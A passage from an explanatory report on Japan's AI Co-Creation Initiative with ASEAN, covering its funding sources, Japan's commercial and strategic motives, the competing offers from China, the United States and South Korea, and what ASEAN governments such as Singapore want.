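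Business groups are looking for more partners. At a meeting in Bangkok in July 2026, the chairman of a Japan-ASEAN business forum reported 410 applications to its pitch events in four countries, according to *Toward the Realization of a Sustainable and Resilient ASEAN-Japan Economic Community* (2026), a press release reposted by LiveNews.co.nz. The applications show interest in working together, but they don't show how many joint products resulted, and the events were not only about AI.

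### Vertical and physical AI

In early October 2026, Japan's government held an online session on the Co-Creation Initiative as part of the ASEAN AI summit, according to *Nhật Bản chủ động thúc đẩy hợp tác AI với ASEAN* (2026), a report by VOV, Viet Nam's state radio. 日本時事新聞 reported that Japan explained the cooperation's progress and promoted "vertical" and "physical" AI. The newspaper's word for "promoted" was *urikomu*, the ordinary Japanese verb for pitching a product.

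Vertical AI is built for one industry or task, such as checking welds in a car factory. Physical AI controls machines, such as warehouse robots. Neither requires the best general chatbot, and a Japanese manufacturer may have years of factory data that OpenAI and Google lack.

The emphasis on vertical and physical AI differs from paragraph 5 of the joint statement, which concerns languages, cultures and values. The two can be combined, since a diagnosis tool in a Cambodian clinic has to give explanations in Khmer. But welding robots require very little language ability, so Japan could export many of them without improving any national-language model. If vertical and physical AI become the main part of the initiative, the ASEAN countries will need to ask for the language work separately.

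It is also hard to judge progress from what followed. Prime Minister Takaichi reported on the initiative again at the Manila summit six weeks later, but 日本時事新聞's account of her report includes no figures for models, projects or people trained.

### Where does the money come from?

The joint statement has no budget, so the cooperation depends on money from several older sources. These sources are easy to confuse, partly because the cybersecurity centre has used more than one of them.

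| Source | What it has paid for | Known amount |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN-Japan ICT Fund, from the communications ministry | Workshops, surveys and reports on digital technology | 2.1 million dollars in total since 2009 |
| Japan-ASEAN Integration Fund, from the Japanese government | Setting up the cybersecurity centre and supporting it until 2022 | No separate figure for the centre |
| Japan's aid budget, through JICA | The centre from March 2023 to February 2027 | 500 million yen, about 3.1 million dollars |
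| Japan's extra contributions to the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity | Training and joint research | No figure in the Work Plan |
| The centre's successor project | Cybersecurity and AI training from June 2027 | "Under adjustment" |

The ICT Fund, the one most closely tied to the digital ministers, is small. Japan contributes an average of about 125,000 dollars a year. In the earlier Khmer example, the computing for one training run of a large model cost about 117,000 dollars, so a year's contribution would pay for one such run and leave almost nothing for writers, editors or engineers. JICA's four-year project at the cybersecurity centre costs about 1.5 times as much as the fund has received since 2009.

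The fund recently paid for a project, proposed by Indonesia, to study the data and regulations that self-driving vehicles would need to cross borders in the region. The project was to compare each country's rules, hold workshops and produce a report. A fund of this size can pay for that kind of work, and could also pay for a comparison of AI guidelines, but not for developing a model and keeping it up to date.

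The Integration Fund is a separate and much larger source of money for ASEAN projects. Kishida promised it another 100 million dollars in March 2023. The fund paid for the centre's first years, when the goal was to train at least 280 people, according to JAIF's *ASEAN-Japan Cybersecurity Capacity Building Centre (Step 2)* (2018). It could pay for AI projects too, but its total should not be counted as AI money because ASEAN also uses it for work such as disaster relief.

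South Korea's aid agency has begun a 25.6-million-dollar project for a national cybersecurity centre in the Philippines, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, South Korea start $25.6-M national cybersecurity center project* (2026). That is about eight times the cost of JICA's current project in Bangkok, which serves the whole region. A national centre has to do more than hold courses, so the two are not equivalent, but the difference suggests how little a regional training project can cover.

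The gap is far greater when compared with Japan's spending at home. In June 2026 the industry ministry announced 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) for a Japanese AI model that will control robots (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project*, 2026). The support could reach 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years (Chen, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, 2026), which would be almost 3,000 times the total the ICT Fund has received.

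A Khmer model would need only a tiny fraction of that sum, so Japan could afford several national-language models. But these models have no budget line, so each project has to compete for aid money, find a company willing to pay, or fit the rules of a fund that Japan set up for something else.

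## Why did Japan propose this, and what do other powers offer ASEAN?

Japan's cabinet adopted its first national AI plan on 23 December 2025, just over three weeks before the Hanoi meeting. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) acknowledged that people in Japan made little use of AI and that investment lagged behind the major economies and even some smaller ones, by a margin that grew every year. This plan and the one that replaced it in July 2026 explain much of what Japan hopes to gain from working with ASEAN.

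### Customers, factories and the digital deficit

About 10,000 Japanese companies operate in the ASEAN countries, according to Tuoi Tre News, so Japan's economy depends on supply chains that run through the region. In May 2026 Takaichi told students in Hanoi that 205 Japanese companies employ about 100,000 people in three industrial parks near the city, and that Canon makes one in four of the world's printers in Viet Nam (*Foreign Policy Speech by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae*). Companies like these would benefit from AI that handles Vietnamese well, for example to search maintenance records or explain safety rules to new workers.

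Japan also wants to sell AI to the region. Tuoi Tre News cites an estimate, without naming the forecaster, that Southeast Asia's AI market will grow about 16 per cent a year to reach 17.2 billion dollars in 2033, nearly four times its 2024 level. It concludes that Japan needs to move quickly because American and Chinese companies are investing more.

Under the December plan, three ministries are to help Japan's AI industry expand into markets in the "Global South", a loose term for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. One purpose is to reduce Japan's "digital deficit". Japan pays foreign companies more for services such as cloud computing and software than it earns from selling such services abroad.

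Selling inspection software to a Thai car factory would reduce that deficit slightly, but helping a Cambodian team build a free Khmer model would do so only if Japanese companies later sold services based on it. The commercial motive therefore fits the "vertical" and "physical" AI that Japan promoted to ASEAN in October 2026 better than it fits the promise on languages in paragraph 5 of the joint statement.

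### A larger say over the rules

In the December plan, the cabinet also said that Japan would take the lead in developing international rules for AI. The plan's governance measures include strengthening the AI safety institute and leading cooperation with "ASEAN and other global South countries", according to a one-page summary by Japan's Cabinet Office (2026).

Japan has to persuade other governments to adopt a similar approach to AI because its market is much smaller than the European Union's and its AI law has no penalties. The EU can make foreign companies follow its AI law because they want to sell to its roughly 450 million people. ASEAN is a good source of support for Japan, since its members already prefer voluntary guidelines and nine of them belong to the Friends Group of the Hiroshima Process. If ASEAN's guides closely matched the Hiroshima Code, Japanese companies that already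 follow the code would have less new paperwork in the region.

### Depending less on others, and being needed more

On 19 December 2025, four weeks before he spoke in Hanoi, Yoshimasa Hayashi told a meeting of ministers that Japan had to develop its own trustworthy AI to avoid "excessive dependence" on foreign generative AI. His remarks are in the minutes of the government's AI strategy headquarters. He used almost the same phrase in Hanoi to describe what other countries wanted.

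Hayashi may have described the ASEAN ministers' concerns in his own words, but he probably did not invent them. Two months before the Hanoi meeting, Cory (2025) reported in *Codeveloping the Model*, a commentary for the National Bureau of Asian Research, that Indonesian policymakers were treating "technological sovereignty" as a guiding principle for their AI rules.

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office document dated 14 July, went further and set two goals for Japan in AI, "strategic autonomy" and "strategic indispensability". Autonomy means Japan could keep its important systems running if a foreign supplier stopped serving it. Indispensability means other countries would need something Japan makes, such as semiconductor materials or data centre equipment, which would give Japan bargaining power.

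The second goal, making Japan indispensable, conflicts with the partnership's aim of making ASEAN countries less dependent unless the two aims concern different things. For instance, Cambodia could own its Khmer text and models while buying Japanese equipment to run them.

The second plan also includes ASEAN. In its summary, Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) lists cooperation with ASEAN and the Global South alongside a stronger Japanese AI safety institute and an international AI summit in Japan.

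### Security and the "Asia Bridge"

At the December meeting, Japan's foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, linked AI to national security, as the Japanese outline of the Co-Creation Initiative had already done. Prime Minister Takaichi has presented AI cooperation and security together from the start. She proposed the Initiative at the October 2025 summit in Kuala Lumpur, where she also promised to expand Japan's security aid to ASEAN countries, including defence equipment, according to Adnkronos' *Takaichi Vows to Enhance Security, AI Cooperation with ASEAN* (2025).

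In her Hanoi speech in May, she gave FOIP, Japan's Indo-Pacific policy, three priorities, including economic infrastructure "for the age of AI and data" and security cooperation. She said Japan had completed or begun 16 projects in 11 countries to support the armed forces of friendly states, starting with the Philippines and Malaysia. Japan is offering a Khmer language model, a civilian project, as part of a foreign policy that also includes patrol boats and radar.

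On 16 November 2026, the day before the ASEAN-Japan summit in Manila, VOV's *Nhật Bản đề xuất Sáng kiến “Cầu nối châu Á” với ASEAN* (2026) reported that Takaichi was expected to make a further proposal, an "Asia Bridge" initiative on advanced technology. 日本時事新聞's detailed account of the summit does not mention the initiative, though it covers her other technology projects, including a science programme called NEXUS.

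Japan may have renamed the Asia Bridge, postponed it or presented it at another of that week's meetings. Until Japan or ASEAN publishes a text, the Asia Bridge is a reported plan, not an agreement.

### Would "co-creation" protect anyone from great-power rivalry?

Jiji Press reported that Japan and ASEAN were working together as the United States and China increased their presence in AI. Angeline Tan and Kei Koga developed this point into a full argument in their Fulcrum commentary of 14 April 2026. Tan works at a policy institute in Malaysia, and Koga teaches at a university in Singapore.

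Tan and Koga argue that rivalry between the United States and China is splitting technology into two camps. This puts pressure on small and middle powers, which can widen their choices by forming coalitions. By developing AI together, Japan and the ASEAN countries would gain a "strategic buffer" against the direct effects of the rivalry, "at least temporarily". Tan and Koga don't expect this cooperation to replace American and Chinese technology completely, and they concede that the projects are at an early stage and "no guarantee of AI autonomy".

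The argument has so many concessions that it is hard to refute, but it is also hard to test because it includes no way to tell whether the buffer works. One practical test is to ask what would happen if an American or Chinese supplier withdrew its service, either by choice or on its government's orders.

A Cambodian ministry with a downloaded model could keep working no matter who had helped adapt the model. Japan would contribute the Khmer data and trained engineers that make it practical to switch to another model. This would provide real but limited protection, since the next model and chips would still be foreign.

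### What can Japan supply?

Japan is now trying to solve the same problem at home with its own AI model, which could receive up to 1 trillion yen from the state. Chen reports that the government wants to rely less on American and Chinese AI, that SoftBank leads the consortium building the model, and that later payments depend on progress. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) names the consortium as Noetra. The government aims to have 10 million AI robots working in more than a dozen sectors by 2040.

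Japan is still trying to build an independent alternative to the leading models for itself, so it cannot yet offer one to ASEAN. In the July plan, the cabinet acknowledged that Japan's gaps with other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025, before the partnership began.

This objection is weaker for the help Japan promised in Hanoi. A team doesn't need to own the world's best model to adapt one to Khmer, test it or train engineers. Japanese researchers have experience starting with someone else's model and adapting it to their own language, whereas OpenAI has never had to start with another developer's model.

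Japan could also share a cheaper way to reduce reliance on individual AI suppliers. Its government runs a platform called GENAI for about 180,000 public employees. In the July plan, the cabinet describes it as an example of "AI Sovereignty" because officials can choose between models without depending too much on any one company. An ASEAN government could build a similar platform for far less than a new model would cost. If one supplier raised its prices or closed its service, the government could send its requests to another. Such a platform would address the ministers' worry about reliance more directly than another language model would, but the joint statement does not include one.

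If Noetra succeeds, Japan will have more to sell. Meanwhile, the project may compete with the ASEAN work for staff, since Japan has a limited number of engineers who can train large models.

### How neutral is Japan?

Tan and Koga note concerns that some countries could become too dependent on Chinese technology, and describe Japan as "potentially a more neutral partner". Japan is a treaty ally of the United States and hosts American forces, so it is not neutral between the United States and China on security.

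Takaichi has made Japan's position more visible. According to The Star's *Japan’s Takaichi lays out revamped Indo-Pacific vision in speech during special visit* (2026), she removed most restrictions on weapons exports, and Japan took part in military drills with the United States and the Philippines for the first time. Her remarks about defending Taiwan had already angered Beijing.

In November, Prime Minister Takaichi wrote an article for newspapers in the region. 日本時事新聞's *高市首相、比3紙などに寄稿 ASEANと「共に、強く豊かに」 パワー・アジア拡充へ* (2026) reports that she promised Japan would remain a peaceful nation, but also announced that it would revise its national security strategy by the end of the year and work further with allies.

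The harshest public criticism comes from China. Dawn's *Takaichi vows more effort to keep Asia ‘free and open’* (2026) quotes Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, who accused Tokyo of "stirring up confrontation between camps". He was criticizing Japan's Indo-Pacific policy as a whole, not the AI initiative, and his government competes with Japan in the region. But Takaichi had made the AI initiative part of that policy, so a cautious ASEAN government could reasonably wonder whether joining the initiative means endorsing the policy.

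Japan may still be more neutral than the other powers, however. No Japanese company dominates AI in the region, so Tokyo could do little damage by cutting off a service. Japan also has its own reasons to guard against Washington. CTV News reported that Japan and Viet Nam had both widened their economic and security ties to try to protect themselves from trade disruption caused by the United States.

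How far Japan could act independently of the United States depends on what it supplies. Washington has little reason to object if Japanese researchers help to collect Khmer text or teach a course in Bangkok. But American export controls can apply to advanced American-designed chips, even when a Japanese company installs them in its own data centre in Southeast Asia.

Neutrality also matters more to some ASEAN members than to others. The Philippines is a US ally and may see Japan's own alliance with the United States as an advantage. Viet Nam practises what its leaders call "bamboo diplomacy", staying on good terms with all the major powers. Cambodia has close ties with China and may find a language project with Japan politically easier than one with the United States.

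### What do China, the United States and South Korea offer?

The other powers' offers overlap with Japan's. Cory's comparison of the American and Chinese offers is the best, though it dates from November 2025. He was also trying to persuade Washington to do more, which gave him a reason to stress China's progress.

China's most visible project is a centre for AI cooperation with ASEAN in Nanning, the capital of Guangxi, which borders Vietnam. By late 2025 the centre had signed more than 65 projects and collected over 450 examples of possible AI uses in fields such as healthcare, transport and farming. Twelve land cables carry data between Guangxi and ASEAN countries. China also runs a digital academy and student competitions for the region.

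These numbers are impressive, but only 16 of the projects, about a quarter, had an ASEAN partner, and signed projects may not be operating yet. The cables are firmer evidence because they already exist.

The United States wants to export the "full stack", meaning everything from chips and cloud services to models and applications. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the goal was to let partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology. He also said he wanted every AI developer in the world to use American software. Cory argues that the offer would suit ASEAN only if buyers could choose parts of the stack and local companies could add their own products. In late 2025 it was still unclear whether the offer would allow this.

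American companies are major suppliers of cloud computing and AI in Southeast Asia, but US government support has been less dependable. The Trump administration cut an aid project on digital policy in the Philippines that included work on AI. It also ended a training programme with Singapore that had run since 2012, though it kept a general partnership programme with ASEAN. Cory adds that American tariffs have made governments in the region doubt how reliable the United States is, and that many potential customers worry about losing access to American computing services.

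South Korea made its proposal in Manila on 16 November 2026, one day before Takaichi's summit. President Lee Jae Myung called it the ASEAN-ROK AI Companionship Initiative (ROK is the Republic of Korea) and promised that Korea would help everyone benefit from AI. *Lee pledges to expand AI, cultural cooperation with ASEAN* (Yi, 2026) gives no budget, projects or conditions for the initiative. The Korean government's own account, *President proposes AI partnership, content initiatives to ASEAN* (Theresia, 2026), is similarly general.

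Lee's record gives some reason to expect more. In 2025 he proposed closer police cooperation with ASEAN, and within about a year the proposal had become a project with working groups, training and visits to national anti-scam centres.

| Partner | Main offer | Terms | What it has delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Models for local languages, safety testing, training, comparison of guidelines | Voluntary, with no budget in the joint statement | Cybersecurity courses and older research projects; no announced language model |
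| China | AI applications, cables, training | No contract terms in Cory's account | The Nanning centre, 16 signed projects with ASEAN partners, twelve land cables |
| United States | Complete AI systems from American companies | Commercial sales, subject to export controls; role of local firms unclear in late 2025 | Widely used cloud and AI services; cuts to some government programmes |
| South Korea | A general AI partnership | Not announced | Nothing yet under the new initiative |

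The Nanning centre collects local uses for AI, which is another reason to doubt Jiji's contrast between "made-to-order" Japanese AI and "pre-packaged" rivals. Japan's offer stands out more for emphasizing languages and safety testing. Even there, Singapore has done more, since its SEA-LION models already exist.

Japan also has trouble competing on price. In her May speech Takaichi argued that excessive dependence on one country for critical goods often results from "unduly low prices", and that buyers should consider other factors. She was discussing supply chains in general, but the same difficulty arises with AI, because companies such as Alibaba give capable models away. Japan cannot undercut a free model, so it would have to compete on support, trust or better terms for the local partner, such as letting the partner keep the data.

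### Why ASEAN accepts several partners at once

ASEAN can accept more than one of these offers. Cory describes its strategy as diversified partnerships, and its nine yearly digital work plans with outside partners are an example. The Hanoi statement does not prevent an ASEAN country from signing a similar text with another partner.

ASEAN treats rival ideas about AI rules in the same way. Turobov notes that ASEAN acknowledged China's Global AI Governance Initiative and also adopted a 2024 statement on safe AI with the United States.

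Having several partners also protects ASEAN governments if one partner withdraws support. When Washington ended its training programme with Singapore, officials could still attend Japanese-supported courses in Bangkok. Governments can use one partner's offer to negotiate a better one from another.

Each of ASEAN's partners brings its own meetings, forms and pilot projects, and a small ministry may have only a few people who understand AI. Singapore can manage nine work plans much more easily than Laos can. Projects can also duplicate one another, as Singaporean and Japanese work on the Khmer language might.

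Having more partners does not necessarily make a country more independent. Four suppliers that all use the same American-designed chips would share the same weakness. A country must also be able to move its data and services between suppliers for diversification to protect it.

### What do the ASEAN governments want?

Most reports of ASEAN's enthusiasm for Japan's proposals come from Japan. *Japan-ASEAN Relations*, published by Japan's Foreign Ministry, records that ASEAN members expressed "high expectations" at the October 2025 summit for cooperation in new areas such as digital technology. Governments routinely say such things to hosts and donors, so the statement is weak evidence of what they would choose.

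Viet Nam's prime minister at the time, Pham Minh Chinh, was more specific at the same summit. VietnamPlus' *PM attends 28th ASEAN–Japan Summit* reports that he suggested more cooperation on high-quality training and on the use of digital technology and AI. He also asked for technology transfer, but for nuclear power rather than AI. The report does not mention a national language model.

Singapore has set out its aims in more detail because it will chair ASEAN in 2027. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, described them in Jakarta in June 2026 (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). Her main priority is to get more small businesses, workers and governments to use AI. Singapore will also invest in shared language models, governance toolkits and training, make it easier to move data across borders, and try to align the region's approaches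 to AI governance.

Teo warned against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty". She argued that most countries cannot realistically own every layer of AI, from chips and models to data and applications. She said they should aim to govern AI well, choose their own technology partners and build their own companies and skills.

This leaves plenty of room for Japan as one partner among several. It also suits Singapore, a regional centre for data that would benefit if data moved more freely. Singapore also supplies AI models, and users have downloaded its SEA-LION more than 200,000 times. Cory, who also favours open cooperation, warns that stricter forms of sovereignty could cut national markets off from foreign technology. Indonesia and Viet Nam may give more weight to local control than Singapore or Cory does.

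Singapore's priorities may shift the cooperation away from building new national AI models. A noodle shop in Jakarta, for example, needs a cheap program that answers customers in Indonesian and keeps its accounts, and existing models already handle Indonesian well.

Japan normally presents its new work plan at the digital ministers' January meeting, so it will have a chance to adjust its offer at the start of Singapore's year as chair.
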